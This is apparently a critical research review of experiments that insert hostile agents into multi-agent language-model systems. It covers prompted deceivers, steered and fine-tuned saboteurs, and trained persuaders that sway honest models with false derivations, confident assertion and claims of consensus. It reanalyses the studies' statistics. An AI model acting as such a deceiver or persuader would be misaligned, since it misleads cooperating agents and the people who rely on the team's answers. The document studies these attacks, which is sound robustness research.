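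When a passage is split, a deceiver does harm both by misleading the aggregator and by withholding its part of the text. To separate these effects in the worst case, the researchers ran a control that removed the deceiver's draft and left the aggregator with the other two. Accuracy rose from 44.3% to 89.4%, only 3.4 points below the honest system, so nearly all of the loss came from what the deceiver wrote rather than from the missing text.

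Three opposers in the second layer lowered accuracy to 64.2%, but three in the first layer lowered it to 23.2%, even though the aggregator never read their drafts. That was worse than the 46.2% the aggregator scored with no help. With the opposers in the first layer, the aggregator read only the drafts of three honest members, each of which had been given the passage and the correct option. The opposers could therefore do harm only by influencing honest members, which makes this an unusually clear case of persuasion.

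The instructions probably made this easier because they required the honest members to take the earlier explanations into account and avoid naming an answer. The honest members could therefore repeat a misleading argument without committing to its conclusion, whereas in a debate they would have had to pick an option.

Wolf and colleagues argue that deceivers did less harm in the second layer because they received honest drafts there, which pulled them back towards the truth. When those drafts were withheld, accuracy with three opposers in the second layer dropped from 64.2% to 9.0%, which suggests that reading honest work may make an attacker less effective.

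Their other test, on AlpacaEval 2.0, did use hostile system prompts. The benchmark has 805 open-ended requests. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the win rate, adjusted so that long answers gain no advantage. The deceiver's system prompt contained the first layer's drafts and the goal of persuading the reader that those drafts were wrong and low-quality. The user message allowed the deceiver to invent research results, news articles and people. The aggregator's instructions already warned that some drafts might be biased or incorrect.

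Llama 3.1 70B alone won 38.1% of comparisons. An honest mixture that included the much larger Llama 3.1 405B won 49.2%, but turning that model hostile cut the win rate to 37.9%, which wiped out the gain from using seven models. With Mixtral as the single deceiver, the win rate fell only from 48.3% to 43.8%. It fell to 38.1% with two deceivers and 24.7% with three.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that larger deceivers are more dangerous, but their evidence for a steady effect of size comes mostly from one model. The 405B deceiver lowered the win rate the most, by 11.3 points, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered it by 7.0 and the larger Mixtral by 4.5. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.1, which is too large to rank the two smaller models.

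### Attackers with a job in the team

Members of a debate all answer the same question. In many teams they have separate jobs, and an attacker may be the only member that does its part of the work. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of organising such teams, with two existing systems for each:

- In a linear team, each member passes its work to the next. MetaGPT has five members modelled on a software company, and Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester.
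- In a flat team, members talk back and forth. Camel has two, while SPP uses a single model that plays between two and five characters.
- In a hierarchical team, some members talk to each other and a higher-level member receives the results. MAD has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse has four members.

They made one member faulty at a time, usually the one that does the main work, such as the coder. The tests were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic problems with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. All scores ran from 0 to 100.

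The headline result is that hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. These figures do not isolate the effect of prompts, however. Huang and colleagues damaged teams in two ways, by rewriting a member's system prompt and by corrupting its messages from outside. Prompts cost 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, and corrupted messages cost 12.1 and 11.3. The average of the four is

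(11.42 + 18.22 + 12.12 + 11.28)/4 = 13.26

and the three structures also average (5.51 + 10.54 + 23.72)/3 = 13.26. The match indicates that the headline figures pool both methods and both models. The paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical drops as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, which cannot average to 5.5 points, although they might if they are percentages of the honest score.

The ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the effects, since hierarchical teams did best and linear teams worst with both methods and both models. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the higher-level member, which receives several versions of the same work and can choose among them. But there were only two teams per structure, so any other difference between the teams could contribute. Self-collaboration and SPP were also tested only on programming, where attacks did the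 most harm, while both hierarchical teams did all four tasks. Depending on how the averages weight the tasks, this could exaggerate the advantage of hierarchy.

For comparison, teams without an attacker beat a single model by about 5 points on average. Giving one agent an adversarial system prompt therefore lowered a team's score by two to four times the amount it had gained from teamwork.

They also moved the attacker from the member that does the work to one that assigns it. In Camel, programming accuracy was 29.3% with a hostile assistant and 25.3% with a hostile user, the member that instructs the assistant. In MetaGPT, it was 26.8% with a hostile coder and 22.0% with a hostile product manager. Accuracy was lower in both systems when the hostile member assigned the work, which makes sense if members trained to follow instructions rarely question them. But a gap of 4 or 5 points is seven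 or eight problems out of 164, which chance could easily produce.

*MedSentry*, the medical study, ranks structures differently. Chen and colleagues gave five GPT-4o members harmful medical requests and replaced one member with their dark-personality agent. An evaluator then scored the result against the American Medical Association's ethical principles, from 0 to 90, with higher scores for safer answers. They tested four structures, in which members wrote to a shared pool, reported to a leader, worked in layers that ended with a summariser, or exchanged messages without a central hub.

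| Structure | Honest score | Score with attacker | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 82.8 | 80.6 | 2.7% |
| Layers | 77.8 | 74.3 | 4.5% |
| Centralised | 75.6 | 71.8 | 5.0% |
| Shared pool | 76.2 | 68.9 | 9.6% |

The centralised row corrects what looks like an arithmetic slip. Chen and colleagues list an average of 72.9 under attack and a loss of 3.6%, but the two underlying scores, 73.5 and 70.1, average 71.8. A single honest GPT-4o averaged 74.0 on the same requests. Even with an attacker inside it, the decentralised group remained safer than that single model, while the shared pool became less safe than it.

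The most robust group here has no leader, whereas in the other study teams with a judge did best. The number of honest agents may explain part of the difference, since Camel's attacker faces one honest partner and the attacker in the decentralised medical group faces four. The scoring also differs between structures. The evaluator read the leader's verdict in the centralised group but the whole exchange in the decentralised one, where most of the text came from honest members. Scoring cannot be the full explanation, though, because the evaluator also read the whole discussion in the shared pool. Knowing whether a team is "flat" or "centralised" is evidently not enough to predict how it will cope with an attacker.

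### More rounds and more members

Amayuelas and colleagues extended their TruthfulQA debates to as many as nine rounds, but the extra rounds did not help the honest members recover from the attack. Once an honest member had switched to the wrong answer, it tended to keep it.

The attack did more damage to the centralised medical group as discussion went on, lowering its full-answer score by about 5% after one round and 18.7% after three. The shared pool and the layered group had their largest losses in the second round and recovered slightly in the third, while the decentralised group lost only 2–3% throughout. In Camel, too, extra rounds did not fix the failing runs. After Huang and colleagues inserted errors into the messages, runs that ended in working code averaged 8.89 rounds and runs that failed averaged 11.57. The longer runs probably involved harder problems, so this does not mean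 that longer discussion caused the failures.

Adding honest members helps more reliably, at least against the attacker's vote. Take members who are each right 70% of the time, independently, as in the earlier example. Five honest members reach a correct majority with probability 0.837. If one becomes an attacker that always votes for the wrong answer, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens with probability

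0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.652

The loss is 0.185, compared with 0.294 in a group of three. Larger groups also did better in the experiments. In the shared pool, the loss fell from 13.4% with three members to 8.4% with six, and Amayuelas and colleagues got higher final accuracy as they enlarged their debates from two to six members.

In those larger debates, accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion. More votes dilute the attacker's own vote, but the attacker can still persuade the honest models one by one, and each one that switches adds another wrong vote.

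### Danger rates

When researchers count dangerous replies instead of wrong answers, the same attack can look overwhelming or minor depending on the measure. In *PsySafe*, by Zhang and colleagues, the process danger rate counts a task if any member of the team gives a dangerous reply at any point, while the joint rate counts it only if every member does so in the same round.

Suppose each reply is dangerous with probability d, independently of the others. For n members and T rounds,

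process danger = 1 − (1 − d)^(nT)

joint danger in one round = dⁿ

With two members, three rounds and d = 0.3, the process rate is 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88% and the joint rate is 0.3² = 9%. Real replies are not independent, because members read one another's replies, but the example shows why process rates near 100% often occur with much lower joint rates. Neither rate measures whether the system's final output was dangerous.

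Both rates also depend on how many members and rounds the researchers count. When every member ran on GPT-3.5 and the dark character was in both the system prompts and the user's message, the joint rate in the first round on 200 harmless tasks was 66.8% in AutoGPT, 51.0% in AutoGen, 40.3% in Camel and 2.1% in MetaGPT. Zhang and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's low rate to its members reasoning before they act. But they counted three members in MetaGPT and two in AutoGPT, and three members are less likely than two to all misbehave.

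Joint danger often fell as the conversation went on. Zhang and colleagues call this self-reflection and again attribute it to accumulated dangerous text triggering the models' safety training. Their AutoGen runs, with 60 harmless and 65 harmful tasks, can be used to check this explanation because the prompt's position varied. The table shows joint danger in the first and third rounds.

| Position of the prompt | Harmless tasks | Harmful tasks |
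|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 16.6% → 21.6% | 4.6% → 3.1% |
| User's message only | 38.3% → 15.0% | 13.1% → 2.6% |
| Both | 50.0% → 45.0% | 38.4% → 21.5% |
| Both, repeated after every speaker | 71.6% → 73.3% | 44.6% → 3.1% |

On harmful tasks the rate fell in every row, and it fell furthest when the prompt was repeated most, which supports their explanation. On harmless tasks it fell sharply only when the prompt was in the user's message alone. Fading influence is a likelier cause there than safety training, because a message at the start of a conversation becomes a smaller and more distant part of what the models read, whereas a system prompt applies to each new turn. The attack by system prompt alone showed no real decline, going from 10 tasks to 13 on harmless tasks and from three to two on harmful ones.

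It is also most likely that both members in these runs had received the character, leaving no honest member. Under the system-prompt attack, the two averaged 82 points on the dark-traits questionnaire with a standard deviation of about 8, so both scored far above the roughly 33 points of untouched members. If both had received it, the joint rate measures how readily two hostile members misbehave together and is little evidence of whether one can corrupt the other. The later medical study measured a lone attacker's effect more directly. It put one dark character among four honest members and found losses of 3–10%.

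### Why the damage varies so much

The damage depends largely on whether honest work can replace the attacker's before the final answer. When Huang and colleagues gave Self-collaboration's coder a prompt with a hostile job description, the team's programming accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.3%. No other agent writes a competing program, so the tester has to repair the bad one or let it through. In MAD, the judge also receives arguments from an honest debater. With GPT-4o, the hostile prompt raised MAD's score on comparing chatbot answers, the only improvement among the prompted attacks. Huang and colleagues suggest that dissent can break up a repetitive debate between copies of the same model, although a small gain on 80 items may be luck.

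The quality of the aggregator also matters, but more on some tasks than others. On QuALITY, one opposer lowered the score by 26.4 points when the aggregator was Llama 3.1 8B, 9.6 with the 70B version and 7.2 with the 405B version. On AlpacaEval, one deceiver lowered the score by 6.2, 4.5 and 4.5 points with the same aggregators, and these differences are well within the error. A stronger aggregator may be better at spotting a poor argument for a specific option than at judging competing advice on an open-ended request.

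The attacker's knowledge also matters. The opposer, which knew which option it had to discredit, did 8.6 points more damage than the promoter in the same position. It was also allowed to make things up, so Wolf and colleagues' comparison doesn't show that knowledge explains the whole gap. Someone writing a standing system prompt could not create an opposer for exam questions without an answer key. Open-ended requests need no key, because the attacker can argue against whatever the honest drafts contain, as the AlpacaEval deceiver did. The AlpacaEval losses of 4.5 to 11.3 points for one deceiver are therefore a better guide to what a system prompt can do in a layered mixture than the 48.5-point loss on QuALITY.

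Honest members also need to be able to check a claim. In a debate over exam questions, each of them can work out the answer. The QuALITY aggregator had no passage to consult, and once Wolf and colleagues split the passage among the members, the others could not check the deceiver's part either. That change alone raised the loss caused by one opposer from 9.6 to 17.0 points. Many real teams resemble the split condition, because developers let one member search records or read files that the others never see.

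Programming suffered most across both of Huang and colleagues' methods, even though anyone can check code by running it. Its average loss was 22.6 points, against 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for comparing answers and 4.7 for translation. One reason is the scoring, since one bad line can make a whole program fail its tests, while one bad phrase only slightly lowers a translation's score. The other is that most teams read the code without running it. Self-collaboration runs code with an external tool, and syntax errors inserted into its messages had almost no effect. Errors in a program's logic did more damage across the teams, because code with the wrong logic can still run.

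All of these experiments compare a group with a prompted attacker to a group without one, so they cannot show whether another method, such as steering or fine-tuning the same member, would have done more harm. A 2.7% loss in the decentralised medical group could mean that the group resists any attacker, or only that GPT-4o played its dark character weakly. To compare the methods, researchers have to turn the same member hostile with each one, keep its place in the group and the questions fixed, and measure the losses.

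## Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared in the same systems

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of making one model hostile in a pool of small open models. The five honest members all started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were each trained further in a speciality: Python, mathematics, instruction-following, conversation or a broad mix of language tasks. The researchers added a sixth copy of the same model and made it hostile with a system prompt, steering, supervised fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning with an inverted reward. The system prompt combined the borrowed persona with the request to answer wrongly "from time to time".

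Yang and colleagues put each hostile member into two routers and two text exchanges. LLM Router is a Qwen model trained to pick a member for each question, and Graph Router is a small network trained to do the same. The text exchanges, Text Debate and Text Feedback, each run for three rounds, and in Text Feedback three other members comment on each answer. In four other systems, which combine scores or weights, they tested only the fine-tuned members.

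The ten datasets cover five areas. CocoNot contains requests a model should decline, and SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions about safe and offensive content. GSM8K and NLGraph (problems about networks, described in words) test reasoning, MMLU-Redux and TruthfulQA test knowledge, and HumanEval and DS-1000 test programming. IFBench and IFEval contain instructions a program can check, such as using a certain word three to five times.

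The paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a large conference on language processing. The abstract there gives the same headline losses as the preprint, 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety. The more detailed scores here come from the preprint.

### The published conclusion

Yang and colleagues report that the prompted member lowered scores by 3.24% in routing and 3.65% in text exchange, relative to the honest systems. The member trained by reinforcement learning lowered routing scores by 12.29%. Steering did the most harm in routing, lowering scores by 21.72% for LLM Router and 34.99% for Graph Router. Based on these figures, they advise looking beyond prompting. They add that their four attackers may not represent more sophisticated or adaptive ones.

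The paper calls its figures macro-averages, a term that normally means every dataset counts equally. These averages turn out to weight each dataset by its number of test questions, which ranges from 140 for HumanEval to 1,000 for five of the others. That calculation reproduces seven of the published figures to the second decimal place, including 3.24% and 3.65%. LLM Router's scores, for example, correspond to about 4,482 correct answers out of 7,307 without an attacker and 3,509 with the steered member:

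(4,482 − 3,509)/4,482 = 21.7%

The table applies the same calculation to every combination of method and system.

| System | Prompt | Steering | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Router | −0.8% | −21.7% | −9.4% | −15.6% |
| Graph Router | −5.7% | −35.0% | −13.6% | −8.9% |
| Text Debate | −4.0% | −3.5% | −4.8% | −1.7% |
| Text Feedback | −3.3% | −1.7% | −7.1% | +11.3% |

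The conclusion fits the routers' scores well, but not the scores of the two text systems, where models read one another's text. By the paper's own way of averaging, a single mild prompt lowered the text systems' scores by 3.7% and steering lowered them by 2.6%, while the member trained by reinforcement learning raised them by 4.8%. Only supervised fine-tuning did more harm than the prompt, lowering scores by 5.9%.

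Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. LLM Router gave 36 fewer correct answers with the prompt, but chance alone would shift the difference between two such runs by about 60 (one standard error). The losses of 175 answers in debate and 115 in feedback are about three and two standard errors. Debate's losses from prompting and steering are too close to tell which is larger.

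### Two datasets that hide the damage

The prompt looks even weaker if every dataset counts equally. It changes LLM Router's score by +0.2%, Graph Router's by −3.3%, debate's by −2.6% and feedback's by −1.5%. The losses in debate and feedback shrink because IFBench and IFEval make up a fifth of the total instead of a tenth, and the attacked systems did better than the honest ones on those two datasets. With the prompted member, the IFEval score rose from 43.8% to 61.4% in debate and from 22.0% to 47.8% in feedback.

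Without the two instruction-following datasets, prompting does about as much harm in text exchange as supervised fine-tuning and more than steering.

| System | Datasets | Prompt | Steering | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Debate | All ten | −2.6% | −3.1% | −6.2% | −1.9% |
| Text Debate | Eight | −7.2% | −5.2% | −7.2% | −3.9% |
| Text Feedback | All ten | −1.5% | −3.3% | −7.1% | +11.2% |
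| Text Feedback | Eight | −8.0% | −3.0% | −8.2% | +8.6% |

There is a reasonable case for setting these datasets aside. The untouched Qwen scored 58.0% on IFEval alone, but the honest feedback system scored only 22.0%, so exchanging comments was already making the answers worse. All four hostile members then raised the IFEval score of both text systems. The gains were largest with the prompted member and the one trained by reinforcement learning, which also scored highest on IFEval alone. The persona prompt contains no instruction to break rules about word counts or formatting. The most likely explanation is that these hostile members had a skill the group lacked, and an honest sixth member might well have raised the scores too.

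However, this exclusion is post hoc. It is based on a pattern found in the same scores it changes, and with ten datasets it is easy to find two whose removal favours a particular conclusion. The recalculation is a reason to rerun the test with the datasets fixed in advance, but it does not establish that prompting and supervised fine-tuning are equally harmful. The finding that prompting did more damage than steering in text exchange is more reliable, because it also appears with all ten datasets under the paper's own weighting.

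### Four members of very different strength

A comparison of methods also depends on how strongly the researchers applied each one. Yang and colleagues ran each hostile member alone on the same datasets, with these results.

| Dataset | Untouched | Prompt | Steering | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CocoNot | 53.1% | 58.8% | 0.3% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| SafetyBench | 74.9% | 71.6% | 2.4% | 71.7% | 37.7% |
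| GSM8K | 33.1% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 34.8% |
| NLGraph | 39.8% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 40.1% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 58.0% | 2.7% | 60.4% | 43.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.0% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 45.9% | 17.2% |
| HumanEval | 93.6% | 74.3% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 0.0% |
| DS-1000 | 80.3% | 79.0% | 0.4% | 81.5% | 42.3% |
| IFBench | 22.4% | 29.2% | 21.2% | 14.8% | 18.4% |
| IFEval | 58.0% | 59.0% | 17.0% | 27.4% | 60.8% |
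| Mean | 57.5% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 45.0% | 28.7% |

The prompted model lost only 2.5 points overall and beat the untouched model on half the datasets, although the paper's appendix describes all four altered models as consistently worse. The steered model lost 53 points, so the experiment compares a slightly impaired model with one that could do almost nothing.

The steered member also failed in a way that doesn't look like deliberate sabotage. It scored 2.7% on MMLU-Redux, where guessing among four options would give 25%. By the earlier formula, a saboteur that had the untouched model's knowledge and deliberately avoided the right answers would score

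(1 − 0.613)/3 = 12.9%

To get down to 2.7% this way, Qwen would have to know the answer to 1 − 3 × 0.027 = 91.9% of the questions, far more than it does. Most of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. The steering may have been so strong that the model could not write coherent text.

The IFBench results fit this explanation. The steered member scored 21.2%, close to the untouched model's 22.4%, although it solved no arithmetic problems. Text can apparently pass some of IFBench's mechanical checks without making much sense, which is another reason to doubt that the dataset measures sabotage.

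The prompted member followed its instruction unevenly. Rearranging the earlier formula b = a(1 − e) gives an estimate of e, the share of questions it deliberately failed:

- On GSM8K, e = 1 − 0.110/0.331 = 67%.
- On HumanEval, e = 1 − 0.743/0.936 = 21%.
- On MMLU-Redux, e = 1 − 0.580/0.613 = 5%.

On the five datasets where it improved, the estimate is negative. The phrase "from time to time" evidently affected the model's answers differently on each task, or not at all. Telling the model to answer every question wrongly would have been a much stronger test of what prompting can do.

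Even the 67% may not all be sabotage. Yang and colleagues capped every reply at 256 tokens, which could cut off a long worked solution before its final number. If the persona made the model write longer replies, its GSM8K score would have dropped even without sabotage. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would show whether they were cut off.

### Why routing favours the crudest attack

In routing, the four methods rank in the same order by damage to the group as by damage to the member alone. The average losses were 3.2% for prompting, 11.5% for supervised fine-tuning, 12.3% for reinforcement learning and 28.4% for steering. The routing formula, loss = s(a − b), predicts this order because a worse member has a lower b. The routing results therefore mostly repeat the solo test, and they do not show that steering attacks a router better than a prompt that made the model fail just as often.

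The formula also gives an idea of how many questions the hostile member received. The steered model was never right on GSM8K, where LLM Router's score fell from 57.6% to 42.0%. If the honest members' accuracy on the diverted questions was also 57.6%, the member's share was

s = 0.156/0.576 = 27%

An equal share among six members would be 17%. A trained router should have learned to avoid a member that got no answers right, so either its training did not include that member's results or it learned very little from them.

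Other routers also select adversarial models too often. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) placed two adversarially trained models in a pool of eight, and its router sent 82–93% of queries to one of those two, compared with the 25% they would have received under an even split. The experiment also tested the six honest models alone to check the effect of pool size, but it doesn't compare training with prompting because both adversarial models were trained.

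Graph Router's scores are harder to interpret because the hostile member's answers cannot explain some of the changes. On CocoNot, the honest system scored 61.3%, and the system with the prompted model scored 30.2%. The prompted model alone scored 58.8%, so the system would have scored about that if the router had sent it every request. Unless the model behaved very differently inside the system, most of the loss must come from the router sending requests to different honest members than before. The honest members may be poor at declining requests, since the honest debate and feedback systems both scored about 30% on CocoNot.

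A test of steering strength points to the same explanation. Yang and colleagues varied the strength, α, from 1.0 to 5.0 on CocoNot, and Graph Router scored between 22.6% and 26.1% at every value up to 4.5. Changing the strength should change how bad the member is, but it barely affected the system. Every hostile member they tried, at any strength, lowered Graph Router's score from 61.3% to between 17% and 30%, and an honest sixth member might have caused a similar drop.

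With every dataset weighted equally, prompting lowered Graph Router's total by 3.3%, but this loss came entirely from CocoNot. On the other nine datasets, the prompted member raised the total by 2.7%, while steering still lowered it by 28.1%. Steering therefore remains the more damaging method in routing, although the size of the prompt's effect on this router is close to unknown.

### Useless answers and harmful ones

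When models exchange text, a hostile member can do damage in a different way, and a coherent one may do more harm than a broken one. The prompted and steered members were both nearly useless alone on GSM8K, scoring 11.0% and 0.0%. In the feedback system, the prompted member lowered the score from 66.7% to 38.3%, while the steered one lowered it only to 65.8%. The 27.5-point gap between these two results is not chance, since the difference between two such scores on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

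The honest members could probably ignore the steered model's unreadable comments. A prompted model still writes fluent arithmetic, and its criticism might persuade another member to replace a correct solution with a wrong one. The model's solo score cannot measure this effect.

The results on HumanEval were similar, though they come from only 140 programming problems. The member that could program did more harm than the one that couldn't. The prompted member solved 74.3% of the problems alone, more than the honest feedback system's 64.3%, but the system's score dropped to 49.3% when it joined. The member trained by reinforcement learning solved none of the problems, yet the system scored 66.4% with it.

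The pattern does not hold everywhere. In debate on NLGraph, the prompted member cut the score from 57.8% to 46.0% and the steered one had no effect, but on MMLU-Redux the two did about the same harm. On CocoNot, the prompt raised the debate and feedback scores by a little over 2 points each, while every other method lowered them. The prompt explicitly instructs the model only to give wrong answers, and the model declined requests as before.

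### What the safety scores count

CocoNot provides more support than any other dataset for the claim that malicious members damage safety. Its score fell by 22.05% on average across the 24 combinations of system and method. A program computes the score by pattern matching, searching each reply for wording that signals a refusal.

One of the paper's examples shows the weakness of that measure. A user asks how to tap a neighbour's phone calls. The honest system refuses in standard assistant language and gets full marks. When the system includes the member trained by reinforcement learning, it says in an odd, kindly voice that prying into another person's secrets is neither wise nor kind, and suggests talking to the neighbour or a trusted authority. This answer scores zero even though it gives no help with the phone tap.

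Part of the measured harm may therefore be a change in style. Training and steering alter how a model writes, so they could lower this score even when the model still refuses. The prompted member kept a high score, perhaps because it kept Qwen's usual phrasing. Scoring replies by meaning could narrow the safety gap between prompting and the other methods, though it might also show that many low-scoring replies were dangerous.

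On SafetyBench, which has fixed options and doesn't depend on phrasing, the score instead rose by about 6% on average when a malicious member joined. The headline safety loss of 7.94% is the mean of that gain and CocoNot's fall.

### Mixed families and larger numbers of attackers

Yang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with five honest models from families including Llama, OLMo and Mistral, and report that malicious members still did harm in five of eight cases. The table compares the changes, in percentage points, with those in the original pool.

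| Method | Graph Router, Qwen pool | Graph Router, mixed pool | Debate, Qwen pool | Debate, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −22.0 | +22.2 | −4.2 | −6.4 |
| Steering | −47.8 | −13.9 | +0.6 | −19.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0 | −13.8 | +4.0 | +4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | −1.0 | −14.2 | +7.3 | +5.2 |

The prompt's effect on Graph Router changes from a large loss to an equally large gain. The prompted member's own answers cannot explain the 22.2-point gain. That member was right on 11.0% of the questions when working alone, so it could add at most 11.0 points if the router sent every other question to the same member as before. As with CocoNot, the router must have changed how it divided questions among the honest members, and this time the change helped.

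Prompting and fine-tuning had more consistent effects in debate. The prompted member did harm in both pools, and the two fine-tuned members helped in both, possibly because they were still about as good at arithmetic as the untouched model. The steered member had no clear effect in the Qwen debate but did three times as much harm as the prompted one in the mixed debate, which is evidence against a general rule that honest models ignore a broken member. Models from different families may differ in how they handle garbled text, but one dataset is not enough to tell.

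In systems that exchange text, adding more attackers had a larger effect than any choice of method. In tests on Graph Router and debate, five malicious members in the pool reduced performance by 88.0% on CocoNot, 58.9% on GSM8K and 51.5% on TruthfulQA compared with the honest systems. With the pool size held constant, malicious members did more harm when they behaved alike. This makes sense in debate, where similar attackers are more likely to give the same wrong answer, which can then win a vote or look like a consensus.

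The fine-tuned members did little harm in most systems that combine scores or weights. With every dataset counted equally, score averaging improved by nearly 3% and greedy soup did not get worse. The contrastive method, which pushes the scores away from the worst member, did not reliably protect the system. It lost 3.6% with the supervised member and 7.4% with the one trained by reinforcement learning, and its GSM8K score fell from 56.5% to 37.1% and 22.0%, respectively.

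DARE TIES, a merging method that drops part of what each model learned in fine-tuning before combining the rest, lost 4.7% with the second of those members. The whole loss came from NLGraph, where the score fell from 51.8% to 14.5%. Yang and colleagues take these results to mean that deeper forms of collaboration are more robust. An attacker with only a prompt can hardly reach these more robust systems, so fine-tuning's ability to reach them matters less than it might seem.

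### Unequal effort behind each method

The researchers also tailored some methods to the tests more closely than others. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained five malicious members, one for each area, and used the matching one on each dataset. Members trained for other areas generally did less damage. In contrast, the researchers used the same prompt of about 200 words for arithmetic, programming and safety. Huang and colleagues' job descriptions, which were rewritten to suit each task, did far more damage in solo tests.

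The main text calls the steering vector a malicious persona vector, but the appendix identifies its trait as hallucination. Steering a model to make things up doesn't specifically push it to mislead its peers, defend a wrong answer or work against the group. A vector for deceit or malice would match the persona prompt more closely, and might have done more harm in text exchange without being strong enough to break the model.

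The strength of the vector was another choice that shaped the result. In the tests on CocoNot, debate scored between 36.2% and 48.7% at every strength from 1.0 to 4.5, well above the honest system's 29.8%. Only at 5.0, the value in the main experiment, did it fall below that level. The paper describes this as a clear decline with increasing strength, but the scores show a gain followed by a sudden collapse. (At 5.0 the strength test lists 20.0% for Graph Router and 16.8% for debate, and the main results list the same two numbers the other way round, so one of the tables probably has them swapped.)

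One remedy is to match the members before they join the group. On MMLU-Redux, for instance, an experimenter could aim for a solo score of 30%. The untouched model scores 61.3%, so the prompt would have to produce deliberate errors on

e = 1 − 0.300/0.613 = 51%

of the questions that the model would otherwise get right. The experimenter would then lower the steering strength until the steered model also scored 30%, and check that both gave a readable answer equally often. If one of them still did more damage in debate, the reason would have to be its arguments or the particular questions it got wrong, since both would be wrong equally often.

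However, if one method can make a model much worse than another can, matching removes a difference that an attacker would care about. To find out which method can do the most harm, researchers would have to search equally carefully for a strong prompt, a strong steering vector and a strong training set, with the same budget for each. Yang and colleagues neither matched the methods nor ran such a search. Their experiment shows only that one heavily steered model harmed two routers far more than one mildly prompted model did, which is not enough to rank the methods.

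## Prompted attackers against trained persuaders

Yang and colleagues trained their malicious members to give bad answers. In a debate, an attacker also has to persuade other models to accept those answers, and several groups have trained models to do this. Ju and colleagues put some of these persuaders and a prompted attacker into the same debate, with the same honest members and questions, so the two kinds of attacker can be compared directly.

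The three honest members run Qwen3.5-9B, and the attacker usually runs the smaller Qwen3-4B. They debate 400 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds each. The researchers run the whole test three times and score only the honest members. The prompted attacker receives a wrong answer to defend. The software fills in that answer in every round, so the model writes only the argument and cannot switch to the correct option. GPT-4o often made that switch in the experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues.

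### How much each step adds

Ju and colleagues start from the prompted Qwen3-4B and improve it in stages. They first train another small model to imitate the honest members, using logged debates, so that it can predict how they will reply to a message. Three stages of training follow:

- In preference training, the attacker learns to write more like the messages that the predictor ranks highest.
- In reinforcement learning, it debates the imitation members and earns a reward when their majority chooses its wrong answer.
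- A second round of preference training uses situations from debates with the real members.

Finally, during the debate, the attacker writes eight candidate messages. For each one, the predictor estimates how likely each honest member is to choose the wrong answer next, and the attacker sends the message with the highest average estimate. The table shows the honest members' accuracy after each addition.

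| Attacker | Honest accuracy | Added loss (points) | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – | – |
| Prompt alone | 61.0% | 7.9 | 18% |
| With preference training | 57.1% | 3.9 | 9% |
| With reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 11.7 | 27% |
| With second preference training | 31.9% | 13.5 | 31% |
| With choice among eight messages | 25.4% | 6.5 | 15% |

The three training stages account for 29.1 of the 43.5 points of lost accuracy, or two-thirds, and the prompt alone for less than a fifth. The order of the steps hardly changes these shares. Choosing among eight messages lowers accuracy by 5.8 points with the untrained model, from 61.0% to 55.2%, and by 6.5 points after training.

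Training and choosing are less distinct than they appear in the table, because the last training stage teaches the attacker to write the kind of message the predictor would have picked. Before that stage, choosing among eight messages lowered accuracy from 45.4% to 34.6%. After it, the attacker brought accuracy below 34.6% with the first message it wrote. The trained attacker also keeps its hostile prompt throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of adding training to a prompt, not the effect of training alone.

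Ju and colleagues trained the attacker only on MMLU-Pro, but the pattern is much the same on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and MedQA (medical licensing exam questions).

| Test | No attack | Prompt | Prompt, best of eight | Trained | Trained, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 68.9% | 61.0% | 55.2% | 31.9% | 25.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 73.8% | 66.4% | 61.1% | 34.5% | 25.6% |
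| GPQA-Diamond | 57.7% | 49.6% | 44.1% | 23.9% | 20.1% |
| LogiQA | 74.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 29.6% | 22.3% |
| MedQA | 84.0% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 43.9% | 33.7% |

The prompt alone accounts for between 7% of the full attack's damage, on MedQA, and 22%, on GPQA-Diamond.

### Which members change their answers

One of the three honest members has a system prompt that describes it as extremely suggestible and inclined to adopt other members' answers. The other two are neutral. If s is the suggestible member's accuracy and n is that of each neutral member, the group's average is (s + 2n)/3. Under the full attack this average is 0.254. Even if the suggestible member is always wrong, each neutral member scores only

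n = 3 × 0.254/2 = 0.381

If all three members start near 68.9%, the neutral ones must lose at least 31 points each, so the trained attacker persuades even members with no instruction to be persuadable.

The prompted attacker may lower only the suggestible member's score. It lowers the average by 7.9 points, which would happen if the suggestible member lost 3 × 7.9 = 23.7 points and the neutral members lost nothing. Separate scores for each member would show whether this happens.

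One of the published debates is about the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in Python. A neutral member first answers 10, then changes its answer to 12 after reading the trained attacker's claim that this is the sum. Ju and colleagues identify three techniques that the attacker learned: presenting a derivation that appears to lead to the wrong answer, asserting that answer with confidence, and claiming that the group already agrees on it. A system prompt could describe all three, but the experiment does not include one that does.

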